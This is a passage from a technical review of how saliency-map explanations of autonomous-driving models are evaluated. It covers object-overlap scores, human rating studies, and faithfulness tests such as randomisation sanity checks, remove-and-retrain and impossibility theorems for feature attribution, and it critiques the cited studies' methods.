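Coverage more than tripled while saliency coverage hardly moved. The second map in the 100-cell example reached full coverage by marking more of the image, and the same may have happened here. For any single image,

ground-truth coverage = saliency coverage × |S| / |G|

so if coverage triples while saliency coverage and the labelled objects stay the same, the marked area must have tripled. Applied to the averages in the table, this suggests that the marked area grew three- to fivefold. That is an inference from averages, which need not obey a formula for single images, and saliency coverages of 0.01 and 0.02 leave a lot of room for rounding.

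Other results also suggest that the new maps are larger. According to Mirzaie and Rosenhahn's supplement, intersection over union with the road surface rose from 0.01–0.02 to 0.30–0.41. An intersection over union of 0.41 requires the smaller area to be at least 41% as large as the larger one, so the new maps must cover a large area. The diversity loss is also meant to spread features as widely as possible, so larger maps would be unsurprising.

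Mirzaie and Rosenhahn explain the flat saliency coverage by saying that their model relies on varied features beyond the labelled objects, and that those objects fill only a small part of the map. They may well be right, but then about 98% of what the maps mark lies outside the labelled road users and traffic lights, so it is hard to describe the new model as focused on them. A simple control would be to shift each map to a random place, keeping its size, and measure coverage again. If the shifted maps also covered 30% of the object area, size alone would account for the gain.

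EigenCAM does not use the model's output, so these maps could not show whether the marked features affected the steering, even if the control gave a good result.

### Weak correlations with steering

To connect the maps to driving, Mirzaie and Rosenhahn calculated how strongly total saliency correlated with steering. TCP-style models produce two steering commands, one predicted directly and one derived from a planned path.

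| Steering command | Correlation, with diversity loss | Correlation, TCP |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted directly | +0.122 | −0.223 |
| Derived from the path | +0.186 | −0.060 |

All four correlations are weak. Squaring a correlation gives the share of the variation that a straight-line relationship accounts for, and even the strongest, −0.223, accounts for only 5%. For the direct command, the baseline's correlation is stronger than the new model's. The paper reports that the new model explains three times as much variance as the baseline here, but the ratio in its table is 0.30, less than a third.

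Mirzaie and Rosenhahn take the new model's positive correlations as evidence that it attends to relevant cues. But Porres and colleagues, who also use CARLA, code left turns as negative and right turns as positive. If Mirzaie and Rosenhahn used the same coding and kept the sign, a positive correlation means only that the maps contain slightly more saliency when the car steers right, which is hardly evidence of good attention. Their statistical tests show that the two models' correlations differ, but not whether either model attends to the right things.

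### When the score rose and accuracy fell

A different training method produced the opposite pattern. *CROCODILE* (Zhang, Deguchi and colleagues, 2024) added a training stage before the model learns to drive. This stage uses the biggest object in each image, on the assumption that it is closest to the car and matters most. The network processes the object cropped out on its own, and also processes the whole image. Training makes the features of the cropped object similar to the whole-image features at the object's location, and different from those slightly to one side. This is meant to stop an object's features from mixing with those of its surroundings.

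Zhang and colleagues then trained the model on 500 video clips to predict which of three actions were available: accelerating, steering left or steering right. They repeated this for versions with 25 to 200 rounds of the extra training. As the rounds increased, the objectification degree rose, ending above all the baselines, but prediction accuracy fell. The loss was modest, since the published accuracy curves all lie between 0.65 and 0.72, but it appeared across several networks. Zhang and colleagues call this a typical trade-off between accuracy and explainability.

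It isn't a general law, though. In *Simplified Objectification Constraints*, Zhang and colleagues trained models on the same dataset to locate objects and to separate important ones from unimportant ones. Objectification degree and accuracy both rose. They suggest that concentrating on a few objects helped because the task required only those few in each scene, and that the advantage might disappear where every object matters.

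### What these results say about cause

Mirzaie and Rosenhahn conclude that better interpretability correlates with fewer infractions and improves safety. However, they compared interpretability in only two models, TCP with and without the diversity loss, and with two models, any two measurements that both changed will appear related. They also tested the loss on a second driving model, TransFuser, and its driving score rose from 19.7 to 29.6. This is decent evidence that the loss can help driving, but it doesn't support the claim that interpretability was the reason, because they did not report object-based scores for TransFuser.

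More likely, the loss had two separate effects. More varied features may help a car drive, for instance by making it less likely to get stuck, and may also spread the saliency map over more of the scene. Higher coverage would then be a by-product, and raising it some other way might not improve safety. The link between coverage and driving would be more convincing if, across the six loss weights, models with higher coverage had consistently driven better, but the sweep reports only driving scores.

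CROCODILE has the same difficulty with the opposite result. Accuracy dropped in its more heavily trained versions, but attending to objects need not be the cause. Those versions relied on features that had changed more since the original pre-training, and the changes might have damaged useful information about lanes or free space. A stronger experiment would train many models with different methods and random seeds, then check whether the score predicts driving performance among models trained by the same method. So far, a higher object-based score has gone with better performance under some training methods and worse performance under another, so it can't replace a driving test.

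### Training towards the score

Researchers can train a model directly for a chosen score. *Studying How to Efficiently and Effectively Guide Models with Explanations* (2023) tests several losses that do this for image classifiers. One maximises the share of attribution inside an object's box, which is the objectification degree's formula applied to a single target. Another rewards attribution inside the box without penalising attribution outside it, so it does not explicitly discourage the model from using spurious features. Training for ground-truth coverage would have the same weakness, because a model could highlight the whole pedestrian and still use the shop window behind.

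Porres and colleagues trained the driving model CIL++ so that its attention in one layer matched masks of vehicles, pedestrians, signs, lane markings and road borders. They found that this improved driving, even with noisy masks, and especially when training data were scarce. But the resulting attention maps look sensible largely because the model was trained to match the masks.

It is less clear how far the model's reliance moves with the map. In CIL++, the layers before the one that Porres and colleagues trained have already mixed information from different parts of the image. High attention at a car's position could therefore pass on information from somewhere else, such as a reflection on a nearby building. CROCODILE tries to limit this mixing, which makes it a more thoughtful approach than moving the hot spots alone. Still, the objectification degree cannot show whether it succeeded,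 because the score measures only where the importance lies, not what the features there contain.

A network can also learn where objects are without its objectification degree rising. When Zhang and colleagues added only the part that learns to locate objects, the score did not rise. They suspect that the network learned the objects' locations in its early layers, but the saliency map came from the last one.

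Akter, Dalla Mura and colleagues (2026) used medical imaging to test directly whether saliency maps that overlap more with the relevant object are also more faithful. For *Localization Gains from Explanation Regularization Should Not Be Interpreted as Faithfulness Gains*, they trained a brain tumour classifier so that its saliency maps stayed consistent when the scan was flipped or cropped. The share of saliency inside the tumour, which has the same formula as the objectification degree, rose from 11.2% to 18.0%. They then tested faithfulness by removing or restoring parts of the scan in order of their supposed importance and recording the classifier's response. The result improved on one test, worsened on another and stayed the same on the third.

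This study used a single dataset and a single random seed, and its images were brain scans rather than street scenes. But in any kind of image, the saliency's overlap with an object can differ from the classifier's reliance on that object. The classifier was right more than 94% of the time on pituitary tumours, although less than 6% of the saliency fell on the tumour. The classifier may have used something else in the scan, or the map may have failed to show what the classifier used, and the overlap score can't be used to tell which.

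## What does a score based on people's ratings measure?

Object labels are only a proxy for what people find sensible, so showing people the maps and asking them is more direct. In 2023, Zhang and colleagues published two such tests for driving models alongside their whole-object occlusion method, and they have reused both in later papers.

### Rating a map and driving from it

In the rating test, participants watch a short clip, look at the heatmap and score it from 1 to 5. In the 2023 version, 1 meant the heatmap was hard to trust and 5 meant it was easy to trust. In later versions, participants instead rate its "persuasibility" from low to high. Zhang and colleagues use this word for plausibility, and they call the average rating "heatmap satisfaction".

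The action-reproduction test hides most of the picture. In the 2023 version, the researchers cut the image into an 8 by 8 grid and grey out everything except the cell that the map ranks highest. They ask which of three actions are available: accelerating, steering left or steering right. They then uncover the second, third and fourth cells, one at a time, and ask again. Participants have to treat the grey area as containing nothing. They also answer the question for the complete image, and a map does well if the two sets of answers agree. For each action, the measure of agreement is

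F1 = 2 × both / (2 × both + only one)

Here "both" is the number of scenes in which a participant called the action available in both the partial and the complete image, and "only one" is the number in which they called it available in just one of them. The final score is the average F1 over the three actions.

Asking participants for a decision is better than asking for their opinion, because they can't do well just by liking the map. But they still use their own judgement, so if the uncovered cells contain a red light, they will rule out accelerating whether or not the model responded to the light. A record of where an experienced driver looked would probably do well on both tests, even though it has nothing to do with the model.

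### What five drivers preferred

In *Comprehensive Evaluation of End-to-End Driving Model Explanations for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024), Zhang, Deguchi and colleagues applied both tests to 500 two-frame clips, using three driving models. LRCN-18 and LRCN-50 process each frame with a convolutional network of 18 or 50 layers and then combine the frames, while 3D-CNN processes both frames together. For each model, they made object-level maps by whole-object occlusion, and pixel-level maps with Grad-CAM, integrated gradients and the plain gradient. Five licensed drivers took part, and at least three judged each clip. The table's last column gives the results of a masking test, which measures faithfulness.

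| Model | Attribution method | Rating (1 to 5) | Action reproduction (F1, %) | Masking test (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LRCN-18 | Whole objects | 4.20 | 74.55 | 30.94 |
| | Grad-CAM | 3.25 | 73.68 | 41.10 |
| | Integrated gradients | 3.31 | 73.07 | 32.01 |
| | Plain gradient | 3.43 | 72.60 | 44.27 |
| LRCN-50 | Whole objects | 3.52 | 75.14 | 40.01 |
| | Grad-CAM | 2.91 | 71.89 | 47.30 |
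| | Integrated gradients | 2.74 | 72.90 | 42.18 |
| | Plain gradient | 2.99 | 73.45 | 46.37 |
| 3D-CNN | Whole objects | 3.82 | 75.74 | 33.41 |
| | Grad-CAM | 3.20 | 73.93 | 38.64 |
| | Integrated gradients | 3.17 | 72.45 | 38.97 |
| | Plain gradient | 3.24 | 73.00 | 39.37 |

The raters preferred the object-level maps, giving them 3.52 to 4.20 against 2.74 to 3.43 for the pixel-level maps. But five people is a very small panel. Using 500 clips averages out the quirks of particular scenes, but if two of the five raters simply like tidy coloured boxes, that preference will still affect the scores. The researchers also couldn't hide which kind of map was which, because the two look nothing alike. Zhang and colleagues themselves warned in 2023 that maps a participant has already seen can easily influence later ratings.

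The gap in the reproduction test is much smaller, at 0.9 to 1.8 percentage points over the best pixel-level method for each model. The scores also overstate how much the maps convey. Zhang and colleagues report that accelerating is available in 450 of the 500 scenes, steering left in 175 and steering right in 205. Suppose a participant sees only grey, takes it to mean an empty scene, and always answers that all three actions are available. If people's answers for the complete images match these labels, the F1 scores are 0.95, 0.52 and 0.58, which average to 68%. The best maps in the table reached 76%, so they did convey something about the scene, but a participant could have got most of that score without uncovering a cell.

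The maps for LRCN-50 got the lowest ratings whichever attribution method was used, so the raters were responding to something about the model as well as to how the maps were drawn. *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods*, a 2022 systematic review of how researchers evaluate explanations, cites an argument that checking whether an explanation looks reasonable tests the model's accuracy rather than the explanation's faithfulness. If so, the ratings would be useful to passengers, who care more about accuracy than about explanations.

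In a 2023 experiment, however, Zhang and colleagues tested whether people liked object-level maps only because occlusion favours large, nearby objects. They trained three simpler models on lists of objects instead of images and explained them with LIME, which imitates a model's behaviour around one input with a simpler model. These models predicted the available actions much less accurately than the image-based ones, yet on average participants found their maps slightly more persuasive than the image-based models' occlusion maps. The attribution method changed along with the model, so the experiment doesn't isolate the model's effect on ratings, but anyone choosing between these models by the ratings would have picked the worse predictors. Zhang and colleagues also found that CROCODILE's maps scored 3.44 with five raters, against 2.48 for the baseline, although its extra training had lowered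 accuracy.

### Testing the preferred maps for faithfulness

Zhang and colleagues, whose VISAPP conference paper is the source of the table, share Zablocki and colleagues' worry about explanations tuned to persuade, so they added the masking test. They grey out the part of the image that the map marks as most important and run the driving model again. If the map is faithful, the predictions should change a lot.

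To compare object-level and pixel-level maps fairly, they mask the same share of the image for both. They then measure the F1 agreement between the predictions before and after masking, plot it against the masked share from 1% to 60%, and take the area under the curve. The range stops at 60% because objects never fill more of an image than that. Dividing the area by the width of the range, 59, gives the average agreement. For LRCN-18, the average is about 0.52 with whole objects, 0.54 with integrated gradients and 0.75 with the plain gradient.

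Whole-object occlusion did best for all three models, and Zhang and colleagues conclude that object-level explanations are more faithful and more persuasive than pixel-level ones.

The result on faithfulness is partly circular, because whole-object occlusion and the test both cover boxes with grey and measure how much the prediction changes. Zhang and colleagues partly concede this, writing that their method "happens to align well" with the test. But they offer the alignment as the reason why the maps are faithful, when it is at least as good a reason to want another test. The overlap is incomplete, since the method ranks objects by covering them one by one and the test covers several at once, but the other three methods did not have this advantage. Painting plausible background over the objects, as Panda and colleagues did, would have been more neutral.

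The three pixel-level methods make a better comparison, since none of them works by masking. The plain gradient got the highest ratings of the three for every model, but it came last on the masking test for LRCN-18 and 3D-CNN. For LRCN-50, integrated gradients had the lowest rating and the best masking result. There is no sign here that raters can pick out the more faithful map by looking at it. The ratings differ by at most 0.25, which is too small a gap to conclude that people prefer unfaithful maps.

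### When the model is wrong

An average rating goes up just as much when a model's mistakes become more convincing as when its good decisions do. Zhang and colleagues, in *Simplified Objectification Constraints*, deal with this by separating four situations:

| | Persuasive map | Unpersuasive map |
|---|---|---|
| **Correct prediction** | People rightly accept the model's method | People doubt a method that worked |
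| **Wrong prediction** | People accept a method that failed | People rightly doubt the method |

In their scheme, an explainable model produces persuasive maps when it is right and unpersuasive ones when it is wrong. This is much closer to calibrated trust than a plain average is. They summarise it as

deceptive level = average satisfaction when the model is wrong / average satisfaction when it is right

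If maps average 4.0 when the model is right and 3.0 when it is wrong, the deceptive level is 0.75. A level of 1 means that maps get the same average rating whether the model is right or wrong. Since ratings run from 1 to 5, the lowest possible level is 0.2.

Zhang and colleagues used this measure, again with five raters, to compare four versions of a driving model. The first was basic, the second added attention, the third also learned to locate objects, and the fourth also learned to separate important objects from unimportant ones. The fourth version had the lowest deceptive level and the most persuasive maps when its predictions were right.

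Zhang and colleagues think the other versions deceived people by highlighting too much. In one of their examples, the map for a wrong prediction marks many objects, including a nearby vehicle on the left, and looks convincing. A distant vehicle on the right may have caused the error, but it hardly stands out because so much else is highlighted.

However, the ratio can mislead, because it can fall even when the mistakes look just as convincing as before. If satisfaction stays at 3.0 for wrong predictions but rises from 3.5 to 4.0 for right ones, the deceptive level falls from 0.86 to 0.75. The best version also had the most persuasive maps for correct predictions, so some of its advantage may have come from this effect. Reporting satisfaction for wrong predictions separately would show whether it did.

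The raters also didn't know what the model had predicted. This was sensible, since a rater who knew the model was wrong might have marked the map down for that. But it means they judged only whether the map highlighted the right things in the scene. A map centred on a red light would look equally good to them whether the model stops or accelerates. A supervising driver would feel the car speeding up and might notice the contradiction.

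### Rewarding simple maps

Zhang and colleagues define a simplification degree to measure how simple a map is. They keep only the pixels with an importance of at least 0.5 and calculate the intersection over union of this area with each object's box. This gives each object an importance between 0 and 1. The simplification degree is the standard deviation of these values, multiplied by 100, so it is high when a few objects stand out from the rest.

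Suppose a scene contains four separate objects of equal size. A map that exactly covers one of them gives importances of 1, 0, 0 and 0, and a simplification degree of 43. A map that exactly covers two gives importances of 0.5, 0.5, 0 and 0, and a degree of 25, because the area marked on each object lowers the other's overlap. Covering all four gives importances of 0.25 each and a degree of 0.

The score would be 43 whether the single marked object was the car braking ahead or an empty van at the kerb. The score also disadvantages small objects. If a map marks a distant traffic light with a blob ten times its size, the light's importance can be no higher than 0.1, even if the blob is perfectly centred.

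A simple map is desirable only if the decision was simple. If a model's decision depends on nine objects, a map that shows only one is easy to read but wrong. Zhang and colleagues avoid the crudest form of this problem by training the model to concentrate on fewer objects, rather than just simplifying the map afterwards. They hope that the simplification and objectification degrees will eventually replace human raters. To justify that, they would have to show that the two scores predict ratings across many models, and even then the scores would reproduce any mistakes the raters make.

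### How far should a persuasive map change someone's mind?

An invented example shows how much a persuasive map is worth as evidence. Suppose that 90% of a model's decisions are correct, and that persuasive maps accompany 80% of the correct decisions and 60% of the wrong ones. Out of 1,000 decisions, 900 are correct, and 720 of these come with a persuasive map. Of the 100 wrong decisions, 60 do. By Bayes' rule,

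P(correct | persuasive map) = 720 / (720 + 60) ≈ 92%

A person who knew these rates should have been 90% confident before seeing the map. The persuasive map adds only about two percentage points. An unpersuasive map should lower confidence by about eight points, to 180 / (180 + 40), or about 82%. In this example, the map is more informative as a warning than as reassurance, but a driver who reacted to every unpersuasive map would be reacting to a correct decision in 180 out of 220 cases.

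How much a persuasive map raises confidence depends on the ratio between the two rates, 80% and 60%. To raise confidence from 90% to 99%, persuasive maps would have to accompany only about 7% of wrong decisions rather than 60%. If a new way of drawing the maps made 95% of them persuasive, for correct and wrong decisions alike, heatmap satisfaction would probably rise, but a persuasive map would leave confidence at 90%.

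### The case for asking people

Zhang and colleagues defend ratings by arguing that a driving model has to yield an explanation and people then have to understand it. Unless researchers test that understanding, they could end up with faithful accounts that are too complicated to follow, which would hardly count as explanations. This is a fair point, since a complete printout of a network's calculations would be perfectly faithful but useless to a passenger. *There is More to Attention*, a study of explanations for vision transformers (2025), goes further and argues that measures of plausibility should take precedence over other criteria because maps are ultimately for people.

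Zhang and colleagues define persuasibility as how well people "understand and agree with" an explanation, so a single rating from 1 to 5 can't separate understanding from agreement. If a map plainly showed that a car was steering by an advertising hoarding, everyone who saw it would understand it, but they would rate it low because they disagreed that the hoarding should matter. The map would get this low rating even if it were very useful to an engineer.

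*Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) says that the person receiving an explanation wants to understand how the system decided, not to be persuaded that the decision was right, even when it was. The paper therefore treats pursuing plausibility as an ethical issue. *A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics* (2022) notes that an edge detector, which only traces the outlines in an image, can produce a plausible "explanation", just as an object detector's output can get a perfect overlap score.

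People can also find an imitation more convincing than the real thing. For *From Scene to Object* (2026), researchers trained a model to predict where drivers look, then showed 20 people 60 heatmaps of real drivers' gaze and 60 that the model had generated. Participants took the generated maps for real human gaze 88% of the time, but the real ones only 56% of the time. These were maps of human attention rather than explanations of a driving model, but participants were judging something they do themselves whenever they drive, and the generated maps matched their expectations better. They would probably be no better at recognising what a neural network had used.

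Bigger panels would make the ratings more precise without changing what they measure. In *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (2026), 65 graduate students with experience in computer vision each judged 60 maps of image classifications, without knowing which model a map came from. They answered separately whether the explanation gave enough information to understand the decision and whether it made them trust the classification. Separating the questions improves on a single rating, but the second still measures how much people trust the classification, not whether it deserves that trust.

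The same goes for *UniDrive* (2026), which describes and locates risks in driving scenes. In its user study, 25 licensed drivers compared explanations from different models and preferred UniDrive's for trustworthiness 82% of the time. *UniDrive* presents this as a crucial step towards human trust in safety-critical systems. But a preference between two explanations doesn't show that either is accurate, or that drivers would trust the preferred one less when the system was wrong. Researchers could check the second point with little extra work by reporting preferences separately for the system's correct and incorrect outputs, as Zhang and colleagues did with their ratings.

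## Does the map show what the model used?

Overlap scores and ratings can't show whether a map is faithful, because neither involves changing the driving model or its input. Researchers have tested maps by making such changes in several ways, mostly on image classifiers, but most of these tests have turned out to be flawed.

### Covering what the attention map highlights

The filter that Kim and Canny added to their steering network is a test of this kind. They scatter 500 random points over the attention map, more densely where attention is high, and use several consecutive frames so that each point also has a position in time. A clustering algorithm groups nearby points and drops isolated ones. Kim and Canny then outline each cluster, set every pixel inside the outline to zero, run the network again and measure how much worse its steering prediction becomes.

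The data covered about 16 hours of driving in California, or more than 1.2 million video frames, mostly on highways in clear daylight. In the Comma.ai recordings, 62% of the clusters had no effect, compared with 58% in recordings from a Hyundai research centre at Berkeley. Kim and Canny do not give a figure for the third set, the Udacity recordings, which had many turns at junctions and produced the largest steering errors.

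More than half of what the plain attention map highlighted therefore made no difference to the steering. Kim and Canny argue that this is expected, because attention has to let through anything that might matter. For example, the network must process roadside bushes to distinguish them from road signs.

The percentages are rough, though. The paper gives no threshold for "no effect", and it measures lost accuracy rather than changes in steering, so a cluster whose removal improved the steering could count as irrelevant. Covering one cluster at a time also misses redundancy. If the left and right lane markings are each enough to keep the car in its lane, covering either one changes little, so the filter removes both. The filter could also keep an irrelevant cluster, because a black patch on the road may disturb the steering whatever it covers.

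### The dispute over attention

Researchers who work on text have debated whether attention explains a model's output. Jain and Wallace, in *Attention is not Explanation* (2019), found that attention weights often agreed poorly with gradient-based measures of importance. They could also swap in very different weights and get almost the same output. Wiegreffe and Pinter replied in *Attention is not not Explanation* (2019) that a model learns its attention weights together with its other parameters, so finding other weights that work for one example doesn't show that the learned ones are meaningless. They added that whether attention counts as an explanation depends largely on whether an explanation has to be the only correct one or just a reasonable one.

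In a driving network like Kim and Canny's, attention is better evidence of what the model ignored than of what it used, because a position with a weight near zero can contribute very little. *Attentional Bottleneck* describes attended regions only as potentially having a causal effect. Adding attention to Kim and Canny's network did not make the steering worse. The average error on the Comma.ai test set was 2.44 to 2.56 degrees with attention and 2.58 degrees without it.

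Even the evidence about ignored regions weakens in a transformer, where earlier layers have already mixed information between positions.

### Scrambling the model

If a map depends on what a network has learned, it should change when someone destroys that learning. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested this in two ways in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. First, they replaced the learned weights with random numbers, one layer after another from the output downwards, and redrew the map after each layer. Second, they shuffled the labels of the training images, trained a network until it had memorised more than 95% of the shuffled labels, and compared its maps with those of a network trained on the correct labels.

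Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed because their maps changed when the weights were randomised. Guided backpropagation failed. It is a variant of the gradient that discards negative values on the way back through the network. Its crisp, attractive maps hardly changed even when every weight was random, and they looked much like the output of an edge detector. Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies Grad-CAM and guided backpropagation maps together, also failed.

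Integrated gradients and gradient times input gave mixed results. The signs of the pixel scores were scrambled almost at once, but the outline of a bird remained visible after several layers had been randomised. The three-region steering model shows why the outline can persist. For any three weights of equal size, gradient times input ranks the lane marking first because it is the brightest region. A person could conclude from that map that the model had learned to follow lanes.

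EigenCAM doesn't use the model's output to compute its map, so it's clear without an experiment that randomising everything above the last convolutional layer would turn the steering into nonsense without changing the map.

Later work applied the tests to other kinds of model. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors* (2023) applies both to detectors. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) randomises a vision transformer designed to produce patch-level maps, and finds that the maps change a great deal. It takes this as a sign that the highlighted regions are what the model sees. That conclusion is too strong, because the result shows only that the maps depend on the model, and a map can do so while still misrepresenting what the model used.

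Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, criticise the use of these tests to reject methods. They point out that a handwritten digit is the only thing in its picture, so a trained network and a random one may both respond to it, and similar maps are weak evidence about the method. They designed tasks in which only part of the image determined the right answer. In one, each picture joined two photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only one of them determined the label. Guided backpropagation highlighted the correct half for the trained network and both halves for a random one, so it passed the test.

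Driving would suit this kind of test. Researchers could train one network to steer and another to brake on the same scenes, then check whether the maps differ as the tasks do.

*Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (Binder, Weber and colleagues, 2022) identifies two further problems with the randomisation tests. First, random noise scores very well, because the usual measure of similarity is low whenever two maps are uncorrelated, as two maps of noise are. Gradients are rather noisy, which may partly explain their good scores. Second, randomising the upper layers leaves much of the network intact. If the lower layers don't respond to the surface of a lake, the upper layers can't either, so a faithful map should leave the lake blank before and after randomisation. When Binder and colleagues tested the maps by covering parts of the image instead, guided backpropagation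 clearly beat the plain gradient and integrated gradients, the reverse of the order in the randomisation tests.

Yona and Greenfeld still accept that a saliency map which ignores the model is useless for explaining it. If a method fails a test of whether its maps depend on the model, the failure is worth investigating, but passing is weak evidence that the maps show what the model used and doesn't justify ranking one method above another.

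### Deleting pixels and retraining

Deletion tests, such as Zhang and colleagues' masking test, change the input instead. They remove a map's top-ranked pixels, and the more the model's performance drops, the more faithful the map is supposed to be.

In *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) showed that removing pixels and measuring the drop in accuracy can be misleading. Their classifier recognised 76.7% of normal test images. When they replaced a random 90% of the pixels with the average colour, accuracy fell to 0.5%, as if nearly all the useful information had gone. But a new network trained on images altered in the same way reached 63.5%, so most of the information was still there. The first network failed largely because it had not been trained on such images. Zhang and colleagues' test has the same weakness.

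Hooker and colleagues proposed the ROAR ("remove and retrain") test. They delete the top-ranked pixels from every training and test image, train a new network from scratch, and measure how well it performs. They repeat the training five times to average out random variation. By this measure, the plain gradient, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation were no better than picking pixels at random. Two methods that combine many noisy copies of a map did much better.

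Retraining solves the problem of unfamiliar images, but the network being tested is no longer the one the map was meant to explain. Suppose a driving model brakes for high-visibility jackets, and a map correctly highlights them. After the tester deletes the jackets from the training images, a new model may learn to recognise people by their shape and brake just as well. ROAR would then give a correct map a low score. Hooker and colleagues recognise that redundant information can hide an effect like this, and they delete different shares of the image to try to detect it.

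The shape of the deleted area also matters. In *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, Song, Cha and Seo (2023) ran ROAR on bird photographs with two "maps" that contained no information about any model. One deleted scattered random pixels and the other deleted a single random rectangle.

| Share of image deleted | Accuracy after retraining, scattered pixels | Accuracy after retraining, one rectangle |
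|---|---|---|
| 10% | 76% | 66% |
| 50% | 71% | 28% |
| 90% | 62% | 5% |

Lower accuracy counts as better here, so the rectangle looks like a much better explanation. A network can fill in scattered gaps from the neighbouring pixels, but it can't fill in a missing head. Song and colleagues then blurred real saliency maps. Blurring cannot add information about the model, yet it improved the result in 76 of 81 comparisons, and in 78 of 81 under ROAD, a later variant of the test. Saliency maps for driving often consist of smooth blobs or solid boxes, the shapes this bias favours.

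More recent surveys have not found a clean solution. *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025) describes Fake-CAM, a deliberately wrong map that can outscore leading methods on the usual deletion metrics. The paper attributes this to the metrics' use of altered images that differ from the training data.

### When the metrics disagree

Tomsett and colleagues, in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics* (2019), used methods from psychological testing to check whether faithfulness metrics are reliable. They treated each image as a rater and tested, among other things, whether different metrics agreed about the same maps. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) reports that they found only weak correlations between the metrics, and that a method ranked top on one was often ranked bottom on another. It recommends using several metrics and reporting where they disagree.

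Some disagreement is unavoidable, because the metrics measure different things. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, prove that three common criteria can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders. Two of the criteria are easy to apply to driving:

sufficiency = output for the full scene − output when only the highlighted part remains

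comprehensiveness = output for the full scene − output when the highlighted part is removed

A saliency map counts as faithful if it has low sufficiency, meaning the model's output changes little when only the highlighted regions are kept, and high comprehensiveness, meaning the output changes a lot when those regions are removed. The two measures can disagree about which map is more faithful. Suppose a model's brake command is 0.9 if it detects both a pedestrian and a zebra crossing, 0.6 if it detects a slow car ahead, and 0.1 otherwise, and that it uses the largest value that applies. In a scene with all three objects, the command is 0.9. One map highlights only the car and another only the pedestrian. Keeping only the car lowers the command to 0.6, while keeping only the pedestrian lowers it to 0.1, so the car map does better on sufficiency. Removing the car leaves the command at 0.9,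 while removing the pedestrian lowers it to 0.6, so the pedestrian map does better on comprehensiveness.

| Map highlights | Only this remains | This is removed | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow car | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.0 |
| Pedestrian | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.3 |

The car scores higher on sufficiency and the pedestrian scores higher on comprehensiveness, and both scores are calculated correctly. The car alone is enough to produce fairly firm braking, but only removing the pedestrian would have changed what the model did in this scene.

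Shanklin and colleagues conclude that anyone who chooses a criterion must justify that choice by the intended use. For example, an investigator who wants to know whether the car would have braked as hard without the pedestrian needs to measure comprehensiveness. A report of "high faithfulness" is incomplete without this justification.

Even a faithful map may not be useful. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) compared three faithfulness metrics and found that all three poorly predicted how useful the maps were in practice.

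### What some maps cannot tell anyone

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved that a large family of attribution methods cannot reliably answer some simple questions about a model. The theorem covers methods that are both complete and linear. A method is complete if its scores add up to the difference between the model's output for the real input and its output (or average output) for the baseline. It is linear if, whenever a model is a sum of separate functions of single features, each feature's score depends only on its own function. Integrated gradients has both properties, as does SHAP, a popular method that averages a feature's effect over many combinations of the other features.

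Four models that set the brake command from a single feature, the brightness of the brake lights ahead, illustrate the problem. The actual brightness is 0.5 and the baseline is 0. The command changes linearly between the columns.

| Model | Command at 0 | At 0.25 | At 0.5 (actual) | At 0.75 | Attribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.5 |
| B | 0 | 0.75 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
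| C | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| D | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0 |

With one feature, completeness requires the attribution to equal the braking command at brightness 0.5 minus the command at brightness 0. Models A, B and C all get an attribution of 0.5. Yet if the lights became slightly brighter, A would brake harder, B would brake less and C would not change its braking. Model D behaves exactly like A near the actual brightness, but its attribution is zero because it gives the same command in the dark as it does at 0.5.

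The general result concerns a person who must decide, from the attribution alone, which of two behaviours a model has near the actual input. Let sensitivity and specificity be the chances of recognising each behaviour, taken for the least favourable model. Then

specificity + sensitivity ≤ 1

and tossing a coin already achieves ½ + ½ = 1. The proof needs two assumptions. The feature must be able to vary around its actual value, with at least part of the baseline lying outside the range that the question is about. And the class of models must be flexible enough to combine the behaviour in question with a few bends elsewhere, which ordinary neural networks are.

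Bilodeau and colleagues also give two results that don't rely on the "least favourable" models, which include some nobody would ever train. For a very simple family of random curves, they prove that the sign of the attribution contradicts the actual slope at least a quarter of the time. They also trained ten networks on each of eight ordinary datasets, and found that integrated gradients and SHAP performed close to guessing in almost every case. Simpler methods such as the plain gradient sometimes did much better on tabular data, but every method was close to guessing on images.

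The image experiments were a harsh test because they measured the effect of changing single pixels, whereas people read a saliency map by its regions. Regions might do better in practice, but the theorem extends to groups of features, so there is no guarantee that they will. The theorem applies to maps made with integrated gradients, such as XPeng's, but not to plain gradients, Grad-CAM or occlusion. This exemption doesn't show that those methods are reliable. Plain gradients are exempt because a slope correctly describes very small changes.

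Bilodeau and colleagues recommend testing the model directly by changing the feature many times and recording the output. In their example, checking whether ten pixels matter takes roughly 20,000 runs, which is feasible for an engineer with a small network. That many runs would catch over 90% of real effects with no false alarms, provided the output can't change too abruptly.

Correlated features cause a separate problem. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves that scores for individual features can fail even on very simple functions when the features are correlated, and proposes scoring groups of features as a partial fix. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof that no ranking of such features can be faithful, stable and complete (ranking every pair) at once. For example, brake lights and a shrinking gap nearly always occur together. One model may rely mainly on the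 lights and an equally accurate one on the gap, so no single ranking can be right for both models. A map can still be faithful to one particular model, but after a software update it might highlight something else even though the car drives as well as before.

### Changing the map without changing the driving

A map can also change while the output stays the same. Suppose a new camera makes every region in the steering model's input darker by 0.1, and the engineers add 0.9 to the formula so that the steering doesn't change. The parked car's brightness drops from 0.1 to zero, so its score under gradient times input falls from 0.5 to zero and it disappears from the map.

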